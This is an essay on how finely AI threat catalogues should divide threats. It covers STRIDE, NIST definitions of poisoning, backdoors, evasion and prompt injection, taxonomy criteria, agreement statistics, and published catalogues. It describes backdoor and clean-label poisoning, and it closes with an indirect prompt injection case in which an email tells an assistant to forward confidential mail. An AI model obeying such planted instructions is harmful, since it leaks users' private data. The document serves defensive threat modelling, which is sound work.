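# How much detail an AI threat taxonomy should carry

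## What threat catalogues are and what granularity means

In computer security, a threat is a way an attacker or a misbehaving component could harm something the system's owner values, such as the system's data or its ability to keep running. A threat catalogue is a reusable list of threats. Most catalogues sort their entries with a taxonomy, which is a set of categories and rules for placing threats in them. Many also pair threats with controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit a threat. A catalogue's granularity is how finely it divides threats. Two catalogues can cover the same attacks at different granularities, with one listing a single broad class where the other lists a dozen narrow ones.

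Threat catalogues help with threat modelling, the practice of working out what could go wrong with a particular system and what its builders will do about it. Practitioners usually work through four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces the wording to revisions made between 2006 and 2014.

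The book chapter *AI Threats*, from No Starch Press, uses the example of a firm that trains a model to classify images and offers it to customers over the web. To answer "what are we building?", the team draws the system. One service collects training images, engineers train the model in a notebook (an interactive programming environment) and save it as a file, and a web server loads that file and answers customers' requests. An administrator reaches the server through a jump host, a secured machine that serves as the entry point to a private network. Shostack now prefers "what are we working on?", because "building" can lead teams to re-analyse the whole product every time they change a part.

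A catalogue helps most with the question "What can go wrong?" Looking at the drawing, the team might notice that an outsider could tamper with the images, or that somebody left a password in the notebook. A catalogue helps them notice threats they would otherwise forget. For each threat, they then choose whether to reduce the risk, remove it, accept it, or pass it to someone else. Removing it can be as simple as deciding not to collect pictures of customers' identity documents that the firm would never use again.

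Shostack splits the last question into whether the analysis was effective and whether it was efficient. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a group of fifteen practitioners that includes him asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. He sees merit in that for beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to define. Choosing a catalogue raises the same difficulty, because a longer list may catch more threats but takes longer to read.

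### STRIDE, a coarse scheme

The best-known aid for answering the second question is STRIDE, a set of six threat categories from Microsoft, named for their initials. In a chart Shostack published while working there, threats in each category violate one property that a secure system should have.

| Category | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker logs in with someone else's password |
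| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters records in a database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user denies an action, and the system kept no trace of it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads data on its way between two computers |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker makes a web server unusable for a time |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers |

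Shostack reports that Microsoft's developers did much better with some structure than they had when asked to brainstorm, but this is a practitioner's impression, without figures. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) calls the six categories rough classifications, many of them irrelevant to a given component, so even a list this short requires developers to rule some out. For example, eavesdropping is a concern for an email server but not for a function that plays a sound, which has no data flows worth eavesdropping on.

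### Attacks on models and conventional threats

STRIDE predates the current interest in attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds to input. The definitions below follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

- In *poisoning*, an attacker interferes with a model during training, for instance by inserting bad examples into its training data. Someone could submit antivirus software to a malware detector's training set as malware, so that the finished detector blocks it.
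- A *backdoor* is a hidden response that poisoning plants in a model, which then behaves as the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. An image classifier might work normally until a picture contains a certain small patch.
- In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.
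- *Model stealing*, or model extraction, uses queries to recover a model's design or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. The thief may want the copy itself, or may use it to prepare stronger attacks on the original.
- *Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone gives away a diagnosis.
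- *Attribute inference* recovers a sensitive detail of a training record from partial knowledge of the rest. An attacker who knows a patient's age and hospital might infer the treatment.
- In *direct prompt injection*, the person using a language model types instructions that override those the developer gave it. The user is the attacker, and may be after forbidden output or the developer's hidden instructions.
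- In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read while it works for someone else. Here the user is often the victim, as when an email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger.

Conventional threats are those that software faces whether or not it contains a learned model. At the image-classification firm, an engineer may leave access keys in the notebook, a third-party library may contain malicious code, a flood of requests may bring down the web server, and an intruder who gets through the jump host can do almost anything to the production machines. All of these threats would remain if the firm replaced the model with a table of prices. Evasion and membership inference would not, because they require a component that learned from data.

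The two kinds of threat overlap often enough to make sorting them awkward. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), describes a company that trains a model on oil-futures data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping commands to a database, and poisons the model by changing the figures. Either kind of attack can also steal a model. An attacker can reconstruct the firm's image classifier through thousands of queries, or log in through the jump host and copy the file. The owner loses the same thing in both cases, but a limit on queries does nothing to stop someone copying the file. The guidance warns that neglecting traditional security helps enable attacks on models.

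### Four things "detail" can mean

When a team complains that a catalogue is too detailed, or not detailed enough, it may mean any of four things.

A catalogue's *scope* is the kinds of threat it includes. Vassilev and colleagues restrict theirs to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional security taxonomies. The No Starch chapter lists exposed keys and disgruntled insiders alongside poisoning and evasion. A catalogue can widen its scope without dividing threats more finely, for example by adding one entry for stolen credentials.

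The *number of categories* is how many classes the scheme distinguishes within its scope, and the *number of levels* is how deep they nest. Thirty attacks in a flat list and the same thirty under five parent categories are distinguished equally finely, but the nested version lets a reader stop at the parent when the differences beneath it don't matter for the system at hand. Granularity covers these two properties but not the other two.

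*Length of entry* is how much information the catalogue gives about each threat. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines elevation of privilege in five words: "Having permissions I shouldn't have". The documentation for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool defines the same category in two sentences, which also cover an attacker who has become part of the trusted system itself. A typical entry by Marshall and colleagues has a description, examples, mitigations, a parallel from traditional security and a severity rating. A team that finds such entries exhausting may need shorter ones, and merging categories would not help it much.

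Writers on the subject easily confuse these senses of granularity. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) recommends thinking of STRIDE as a more fine-grained version of the older triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. But in Shostack's chart, three STRIDE categories match the triad one for one, and the other three protect authentication, non-repudiation and authorisation. On that reading, STRIDE has more categories because it covers more properties, not because it divides the original three.

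### Poisoning at three levels

A single attack shows what a change of level does when everything else stays still. Suppose a team trains a malware detector on files that the public submits, with labels from antivirus tools. Its threat list could contain any one of these entries, all about equally long:

- Poisoning: an attacker corrupts the training data.
- Backdoor poisoning: an attacker corrupts the training data so that files with a hidden trigger pass as harmless.
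- Clean-label backdoor poisoning: an attacker plants such a trigger without control over the labels of the training files.

The broad entry is enough for some decisions. The team can restrict who contributes data, record where each file came from, and screen the set for odd samples before training. It might also monitor the detector's accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this usually exposes poisoning meant to ruin a model's overall performance, because that performance drops sharply.

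The team would see a gap in that plan after reading the second entry. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, so accuracy on ordinary test files can stay high even when the model has one. The team could then consider other controls, such as methods that try to reconstruct the trigger and methods that inspect the finished model for signs of tampering. Their weakness is that they generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern.

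The narrowest entry shows that anyone who can submit a file could carry out the attack, even without access to the labelling process. Searching for mislabelled files won't catch them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on malware classifiers in which two established techniques for cleaning training data failed against exactly this attack. The drawback for the attacker is that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. This third level of detail describes the team's actual situation, but a firm that collects and labels all its data in-house might learn little from it.

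The number of levels in a taxonomy also depends on what it sorts by. The three entries above nest because each narrows the method of attack. The index at the front of the NIST taxonomy sorts by the attacker's goal, so its part on predictive models has no single category for poisoning. It lists the varieties of poisoning under availability, integrity and supply chain, with backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors at the same level. Since June 2025, the taxonomy's publication page has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so some of this may change.

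### What people use a catalogue for

The right level of detail depends on what a team wants to do with the list, and one organisation may want to use it for several purposes.

In a design review, people who know the system and people who know security look for problems together while the design is still easy to change. Broad categories can be very useful here if they come with good questions. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?", which applies to every variety of poisoning. Their document has two parts for this reason. The first consists largely of such questions and is for both security engineers and data scientists. The second catalogues specific attacks and mitigations, mainly for the data scientists doing the implementation.

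Testing and detection require finer categories, because a category like "evasion" is too broad to define a test. A tester has to know whether the attacker would see the model's confidence scores or only its final answers, because the methods of attack differ. The available test suites are also specific. Among those that Vassilev and colleagues list, JailbreakBench measures whether users' prompts can get a model to break its restrictions. AgentDojo measures whether data from external tools can hijack an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions. A team that has listed only "prompt injection" as a threat does not yet know which of these suites to run.

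It is harder to say how much detail incident reporting needs. The person who files a report often knows the symptom before the cause. If a detector starts to miss a family of ransomware, the attacker may have poisoned its training data or may have disguised the files, and people who must choose an exact subcategory on the first day will guess. But some distinctions affect the response immediately. Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as only important, and they would send membership inference to a privacy team rather than a security team. They leave incident triage to a separate document. Anyone who wants to compare reports across years also benefits from stable categories.

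Threat catalogues also help teams communicate. Shostack observes that executives and engineers can talk past each other about what might go wrong. Plain, broad terms help here. The No Starch chapter draws on ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, but regroups its categories into six broader ones because readers new to security find it hard to see how the originals map onto a system. Specialists in different fields may use different terms for the same threat. Researchers who study attacks on models use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's parameters and the exposure of personal data, while a traditional security engineer would call the first "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy partly to give such groups a common language, and for that purpose exact definitions matter more than a short list.

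A finer catalogue can reveal a threat that a broad name hides and point to the control that would stop it, but it takes more time, confuses some readers and needs more upkeep. A catalogue with a wider scope can cover, for example, a stolen password that would enable an attack on the model, but it also gives the team more entries to read and rule out.

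## Theory of when a finer category is worth having

Researchers who study classification have proposed general tests of a good taxonomy. A designer can use them to help see what adding a category to a threat catalogue would gain and lose, but not to work out how many categories it should have. To decide on a particular category, a team also needs to know what it would do differently with the extra detail and how much time the detail would take.

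### Tests of a good taxonomy

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. Thirty of them did not identify the method used to develop the taxonomy. The taxonomies ranged from two-by-two grids to ones with more than ten dimensions, and the field had no agreed number of dimensions.

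They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values. The values must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one value on each dimension. For attacks on models, one dimension might be when the attack happens, with the values "during training" and "after training". A plain list of threats has only one dimension.

Nickerson and colleagues then give five conditions that a useful taxonomy must meet. The last column of the table applies them to threat catalogues.

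| Condition | What it requires | Question about a threat catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Few enough dimensions and values to grasp | Can a reviewer use it without losing track? |
| Robust | Enough of them to tell objects apart | Does it separate attacks that need different treatment? |
| Comprehensive | A place for every known object | Where does theft of a model file go? |
| Extendible | Room for new dimensions and values | Could an editor add prompt injection without redoing the rest? |
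| Explanatory | An object's place tells the reader something about it | Does the label "evasion" tell a reader that the attacker left the training data alone? |

Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that conciseness, which sets a maximum number of categories, can conflict with robustness, which sets a minimum. They leave the calculation of both limits to future research. The one figure they suggest, seven dimensions plus or minus two, comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. A designer can't use it to decide whether poisoning should be one category or three.

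They do say that the choice should start from the taxonomy's purpose. Technically minded buyers might want computers sorted by processing power, while buyers who care about applications might need them sorted by how people interact with the machine. Neither taxonomy is the single correct one, and the same is true of catalogues meant for design reviews and for testing.

The older security literature is stricter about overlap. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, hold that a taxonomy should identify each item uniquely, as biologists give each species one position on a tree. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, list six tests from earlier work by Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable (different people classify the same item the same way), accepted and useful.

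Attacks rarely fit such categories neatly. Howard and Longstaff found overlaps in a published list of 24 attack terms. A virus, for example, can contain a logic bomb, code that waits for some condition before it does damage. Real attackers also combine methods, so one incident may belong under several terms. They argue that a complete list would also be unmanageably long. They also considered a scheme with only three categories (corruption, leakage and denial of service). Many attacks fit exactly one, but knowing which one gives an analyst little insight. They conclude that even a satisfactory taxonomy will fall short on some of the tests.

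Designers sometimes knowingly let a taxonomy fail a test. *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors* (Álvarez and Petrović, 2018; first appeared in 2002) repeats the six tests and then classifies web attacks by nine criteria. One criterion is the part of a web request that the attack uses, such as a cookie. An attack can use several parts at once, so the values are not mutually exclusive. Álvarez and Petrović acknowledge this but keep the criterion because it provides useful information.

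A designer can make any taxonomy nominally exhaustive by adding a category called "other". Howard and Longstaff criticize an earlier taxonomy of security flaws for having such categories, because they suggest that it did not cover everything. Stikvoort (2012), in *Incident Classification / Incident Taxonomy according to eCSIRT.net*, deliberately includes one in a scheme for incident response teams. If the number of incidents under "other" grows, the teams know that the scheme needs revision. This seems the better approach for attacks on models, where new methods keep appearing. CESNET's *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII* warns that taxonomies usually change too rarely to keep up with new types of incident. However, frequent changes make it harder to compare incidents from year to year.

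### A taxonomy with 29 tiers

Zhang (2026) applied the conditions from Nickerson and colleagues to a new taxonomy in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The taxonomy classifies the people who might misuse an AI model, not their attacks. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could then copy and modify.

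The taxonomy has six dimensions: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five, which makes 29 in all. A developer describes an attacker by choosing one tier on each dimension, so the taxonomy can express 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, compared with 29 for a flat list of the same length. Several short dimensions therefore ease the conflict between conciseness and robustness, although the user has to make six judgements instead of one.

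Zhang gives two sample profiles to show why the distinctions matter. One is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with more money and technical skill but little knowledge of their target. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide the fact that they require different tests of the model. For the microbiologist, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps experts with planning. For the criminals, evaluators should check whether it supplies the knowledge the group lacks.

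In a self-assessment, Zhang concludes that the taxonomy meets all five conditions. Its six dimensions fall within Miller's range, for instance, and an editor could add another as a new row. But the sample profiles cast doubt on how clear the tiers are. The microbiologist has minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals have "intermediate" technical fluency, the name of the second tier, but Zhang assigns the third. They also rent their infrastructure, but Zhang places them in a tier for attackers who own and control theirs. So three of the twelve placements look too high by the taxonomy's own definitions, and other users could easily make similar mistakes.

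The self-assessment records one designer's judgement that the scheme is well built, and it also can't show that the taxonomy is useful. Nickerson and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, and the only sufficient condition they offer is that "a taxonomy is useful if others use it", which they concede is tautological. In practice, then, someone has to observe its use over time. Zhang reports no trial with developers, and no test of whether two people would give the same attacker the same profile.

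Weak evaluation is common in this field. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) analysed 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems. It found that researchers applied the 2013 method without consistency or transparency, and that they needed more guidance on evaluation.

### A rule for splitting

The general tests don't settle how finely to divide a category, so a team needs a more practical rule. A reasonable one is to split a category only if its parts would lead to a different control, test, priority or owner (the person responsible for dealing with the threat). One difference is enough.

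The rule follows from what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better someone can choose after learning a fact. Suppose a category covers two attacks, which occur with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Under the best single response to the whole category, the attacks cause expected losses of L₁ and L₂. Under the best separate response to each, the losses are S₁ and S₂. The split then saves

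q₁(L₁ − S₁) + q₂(L₂ − S₂),

less the cost of the separate responses and of the time spent telling the attacks apart. If the best separate responses are both the same as the joint one, the two brackets are zero and the team has spent that time for nothing.

If a team trains a malware detector on files from the public, an attacker could poison it with a backdoor or by label flipping. Label flipping means getting wrong labels into the training set, such as "harmless" on malware. Restricting who can contribute files helps against both attacks, but the team would treat them differently in other ways.

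| | Label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Compare labels from several independent tools | Inspect the finished model for a trigger |
| Owner | Whoever manages the labelling | Whoever approves the model for release |
| Test | Measure accuracy on files with trusted labels | Look for a pattern that makes malware pass |
| Priority | Lower if it causes general errors that the team would soon notice | Higher, because the attacker can choose when to use it |

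This team should split the category. A firm that rents a finished detector from a supplier may not need to, because it controls neither the labelling nor the training. It might instead ask how the supplier deals with poisoning. Hardly any team would benefit from dividing backdoors by whether the trigger sits at the start or the end of a file if the same inspection finds both.

There is a problem with these two names, though, which is that they overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor *by* flipping labels, if he adds the trigger to some malware and has those files marked as harmless. "Label flipping" describes the attacker's method and "backdoor" describes the result. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, classified intrusions by technique and by result, and introduced the term "dimension" for this kind of distinction. Doing the same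 for poisoning gives four combinations, each with its own set of checks:

| | General loss of accuracy | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Check labels and measure accuracy | Check labels and look for a trigger |
| Correct labels, altered files | Measure accuracy | Look for a trigger |

The grid's categories no longer overlap, but they still don't cover every attack. An attacker might want the detector to pass one particular file that contains no trigger, and the grid would need a third column for that.

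One objection to the rule is that it assumes people already know about the threats they are sorting. An engineer who reads only "poisoning" may settle for accuracy tests. Seeing "backdoor" on the list could show the engineer that those tests are not enough, even if an expert would have handled both threats under one heading.

The objection is right that a team should judge a split by what its actual reviewers would do with and without it, not by what a perfectly informed expert would do. If reviewers overlook backdoors without the extra entry, the entry changes which controls they choose, so it passes the rule. But reminding people of a threat doesn't always require a separate category. Stikvoort turned the subcategories of an earlier incident scheme into examples under each main category. A catalogue could likewise have one entry for poisoning that mentions label flipping and backdoors.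 Reviewers would see both terms but have only one entry to assess. They might skim the examples, however, whereas separate entries would make them give an answer for each.

Another objection is that an organisation can merge narrow categories later, but can't divide a broad one unless it kept the details of each incident. This matters because future analysts may want distinctions that today's decisions don't require. That is a good reason to keep a detailed description of each incident, but not necessarily to have many categories. CESNET notes that organisations exchanging incidents usually attach more detailed information to the basic description when they have it, and that reports on trends don't need a very detailed division.

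### The cost of checking more categories

Even a split that passes the rule takes time to use. The simple calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to show how much time it takes and how far broad categories can reduce it.

Suppose a team has drawn its system as n elements, such as a web server, a training job and a data store. Its catalogue has k parent categories with m subcategories each. If the team considers every subcategory for every element, it makes

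n × k × m checks.

Alternatively, the team can start with the parents. For each element, it asks whether a parent category could apply at all, and looks at the subcategories only if the answer is yes. If a share p of these parent checks gets a yes, the team makes nk checks of parents and nkpm checks of subcategories, or

nk(1 + pm) checks in total.

Screening saves time when 1 + pm is less than m, which means p is below 1 − 1/m. With ten subcategories per parent, screening saves time only if fewer than 90% of parent checks survive. With two per parent, the limit drops to 50%, because there are fewer subcategories to skip.

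Suppose a system has 12 elements, a catalogue has ten parent categories with ten subcategories each, and each check takes three minutes. Checking every element against the flat list of subcategories takes 1,200 checks, or 60 hours. Screening by parent category first takes 120 checks. If a quarter of those don't rule out the parent, the subcategories take another 300 checks, for a total of 21 hours. The next table changes only the number of subcategories per parent.

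| Subcategories per parent | Flat list | Screening parents first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 5 | 30 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 10 | 60 hours | 21 hours |
| 20 | 120 hours | 36 hours |

One more subcategory under every parent adds six hours of work with the flat list but an hour and a half with screening. So a catalogue with good parent categories can be finer without adding as much work. The 21-hour total for screening assumes that a parent check takes no longer than any other, but "could anyone poison this component?" may be harder to answer than a question about one specific method. If parent checks take twice as long, the total rises to 27 hours, still less than half of the flat list's 60.

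When screening, a team that wrongly dismisses a parent category also misses all its subcategories. For example, a team that collects and labels its own images might rule out poisoning, forgetting that it started from a model somebody else trained, which could already contain a backdoor. An entry for backdoors in downloaded models might have reminded them, but the team skipped it when they ruled out poisoning.

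Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers wrongly dismiss a relevant parent 10% of the time, and miss a relevant subcategory 10% of the time when they look at it. They find 90% of the relevant threats with the flat list, but only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) with screening. Screening also causes misses in groups. If four relevant threats share a parent, screening has at least a one-in-ten chance of missing all four for that element. With the flat list, the chance is one in ten thousand if the errors are independent.

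The independence assumption favors the flat list, because people who work through 1,200 checks get tired, and someone who misunderstands backdoors will probably misjudge several related entries. If the error rate on the flat list rose to 20%, reviewers would find 80% of the threats, slightly fewer than with screening, after almost three times the work. A team can make screening safer by dismissing a parent category only for a stated reason that a colleague can check, and by checking the subcategories whenever it is unsure.

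### Agreement between classifiers

Finer categories can also make a taxonomy less repeatable. Two analysts who both file an incident under "poisoning" may disagree once that category is split, with one choosing label flipping and the other a backdoor. If they already disagreed about the broad category, splitting it cannot make them agree. The raw percentage of agreement can therefore only fall or stay the same as categories become finer.

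Raw percentages can mislead, because people sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often use a statistic that corrects for this, called Cohen's kappa after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the two people would match if each assigned categories at random at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

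Suppose analysts A and B each classify the same 100 incidents as label flipping, backdoor or evasion, with these invented results:

| | B: label flipping | B: backdoor | B: evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: label flipping | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| A: backdoor | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| A: evasion | 5 | 5 | 40 |

The first merge combines label flipping and backdoor into "poisoning". The analysts then agree on 40 cases of poisoning and 40 of evasion, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each analyst uses each category half the time, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

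With all three categories, they agree on 14 + 14 + 40 = 68 of the 100 cases, or 0.68. Expected agreement also falls, to 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.375, because random choices match less often when there are more options. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or about 0.49. The finer scheme is less reliable even after correcting for chance.

Splitting a category can raise kappa as well as lower it. Of the 40 incidents that both analysts call poisoning, they agree on the subcategory in 28. If they had agreed on all 40, with each analyst's totals unchanged, observed agreement would have stayed at 0.80 and kappa would have risen to 0.68. Agreement on 35 of the 40 would have left kappa the same as before the split. The effect depends on whether people can apply the new boundary with the information they have, and an incident report may not give them much.

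When a category is rare, a high rate of agreement can hide poor agreement about what belongs in it. Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into conventional threats and attacks on models. They agree that 90 are conventional and two are attacks on models, and they disagree about the other eight, with each analyst calling four of them attacks on models. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.29, because two people who call nearly everything conventional will usually match by chance.

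Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Confusing a backdoor with label flipping counts the same as confusing it with evasion, although after the first mistake the team would still check the training data. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, but somebody has to choose the weights. Stikvoort strongly advises organisations that exchange incident reports to use only the main categories, because subcategories would cause much confusion. A single organisation could use the subcategories internally, but Stikvoort questions whether they would be worth the extra analysis effort.

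## How detailed current AI threat catalogues are

Published catalogues of threats to AI systems range from ten entries to more than five hundred. The shortest come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes top-ten lists of security risks. OWASP released the third version of its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) offers this list to developers, architects and security teams. It released a separate list for AI agents in December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025).

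The longer catalogues serve different readers. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks and harmful content for developers, security teams and compliance staff. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is for auditors and risk managers who must estimate what a failure would cost. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) gives developers, lawyers and policymakers shared terms for 17 ways a model can fail. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a list of 78 risks in January 2020, which Shostack reviewed in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built the largest taxonomy, in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, to find out which attacks public tests overlook. The NIST taxonomy is mainly for people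 who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*.

| Catalogue | Intended users | Unit classified | Levels and counts | Scope | Links to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST), March 2025 | Designers, deployers, evaluators, governance staff | Attack | Attacker's goal, then attack; no headline total | Attacks that exploit machine learning itself | Mitigations and their limits |
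| OWASP, LLM list, August 2026 | Developers, architects, security teams | Risk | One level: 10 | Most critical risks for LLM applications | Mitigations, plus mappings to other catalogues |
| OWASP, agent list, December 2025 | Security teams | Risk | One level: 10 | Most critical risks for AI agents | Mitigations |
| Microsoft failure modes, 2019 | Developers, incident responders, lawyers, policymakers | Way of failing | Two groups: 11 deliberate, 6 accidental | Failures with or without an attacker | In companion guidance |
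| Berryville Institute, version 1.0, January 2020 | Machine-learning engineers, security practitioners | Risk | 9 components with 78 risks; 10 system-wide risks | Risks in a system's design, mostly without infrastructure | For some risks and components |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco), December 2025 | Developers, security and compliance teams | Attacker's goal, method, variant | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques | Attacks, supply chain, harmful content | Incomplete |
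| Huwyler, November 2025 | Auditors, risk managers, compliance staff | Attack or failure | 9 domains, 53 sub-threats | Security, fairness and reliability | ISO and NIST references by domain |
| Iyer and colleagues, May 2026 | Designers of tests | Attack, or method of finding attacks | 6 categories, then subcategories, then 507 leaves | Attacks on an LLM in use | None |

### Why the counts are hard to compare

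Cisco's 112 subtechniques and OWASP's ten risks count different things, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much more detailed Cisco's list is. An OWASP risk is a broad problem that an application might have, while a Cisco subtechnique is one variant of one method. Berryville ties most of its risks to parts of a system, so the same kind of tampering can appear once for the raw data and again for the inputs. Differences in scope also affect the counts. Cisco's list includes 25 types of harmful content, such as profanity and unauthorised legal advice. Fifteen of Huwyler's 53 sub-threats concern bias, unreliable output or drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), and most of those fifteen need no attacker.

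A catalogue's level of detail also varies between branches. Huwyler lists eight kinds of poisoning, including label flipping and backdoors, but has only one entry for prompt injection. Cisco lists three subtechniques under training-data poisoning and six under direct and indirect prompt injection. Huwyler's divisions would therefore be more useful to a team that trains its own malware detector, and Cisco's to a team that builds an email assistant.

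Subtechniques sometimes add very little. Thirteen of Cisco's 40 techniques have exactly one. The only subtechnique of membership inference is "Presence Detection", which is another name for the same attack, so a reviewer who has already considered the technique has nothing further to decide. Cisco left out a fourth level, "procedures", which would record exact tools and payloads, such as a particular way of encoding a malicious prompt. Chang and colleagues judged these too numerous and too quick to change to be worth cataloguing.

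Long lists are also harder to keep consistent. Huwyler gives the number of sub-threats as 52 in one place and 53 elsewhere, and the published lists add up to 53. The lists also contain near-duplicates, such as "Tainted Open-Source Models" under poisoning and "Compromised Pre-trained Model" under supply chain. In Cisco's report, the main text uses the number 1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection, but the appendix uses it for goal manipulation. An organisation that files incidents by number could confuse the two, although Cisco maintains a newer edition online that may have fixed this. NIST also intends its labels to be used for reference. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the new index allows fine-grained references to attacks and mitigations and helps firms build products that check compliance.

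Combining catalogues produces a longer list but doesn't settle how to divide it. *A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (Jilch, 2021) merged lists from Berryville, Microsoft, MITRE, NIST and two other bodies into 157 risks and threats, arranged in ten groups. Nine groups correspond to stages or parts of an AI system, such as raw data and output. The tenth, for broad, system-wide concerns, takes up about 21 of the merged list's 48 pages. Page counts are a rough measure, but they suggest that many threats did not belong to any one component.

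### One attack in five catalogues

Indirect prompt injection shows how finer labels help someone choose controls. Suppose a company's assistant reads employees' email and can send replies. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential mail to an outside address.

The closest entry in Huwyler's taxonomy is "Prompt Injection", listed under misuse with deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI tools. An engineer who reads only this entry might filter what employees type and suspend the accounts of those who abuse the assistant. Neither control would stop the stranger, who has no account. Listing the entry under misuse makes it easy to think of the user as the attacker, though the label itself isn't wrong.

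Vassilev and colleagues list direct and indirect prompt injection separately. This is probably the most valuable distinction, because an engineer learns from it that the dangerous text arrives in the data. The company could require an employee's approval before the assistant sends mail to new addresses, or prevent it from using confidential messages while it processes mail from strangers. These controls limit the damage even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

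Cisco divides indirect injection into instruction manipulation, obfuscation and multi-agent attacks. The engineer can learn from "Obfuscation" that a filter looking for plain commands can miss encoded ones, so it should decode messages before checking them. "Multi-Agent" matters mainly if the assistant takes messages from other AI agents, since the company would then have to check those as well as the mail. Cisco puts instructions hidden in images, audio and video under a different technique, so an engineer who reads only the entry for indirect injection could overlook attachments.

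Iyer and colleagues divide prompt injection, which they define as injection through external data, into 47 leaves, their name for the lowest-level categories:

- 19 concern agents and tools, including attacks from one agent on another.
- 15 concern sources of data, such as web pages and files.
- 8 concern images and other media.
- 4 concern timing and stored state, such as an agent's memory.
- 1 covers attacks that combine several payloads.

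Some of these would change the company's plan. If an attacker can plant an instruction in the assistant's memory, deleting the original email won't remove it, so someone needs to be able to inspect and clear the memory. If the attacker can write a tool's description, the company should approve each tool and check it again when its description changes. But many of the divisions between data sources lead to the same control. For instance, the taxonomy has a leaf for malicious calendar invitations, which the company can treat as untrusted text, just like emails. The leaf is still a useful reminder that the assistant reads the calendar, though an example under a broader entry could do that too.

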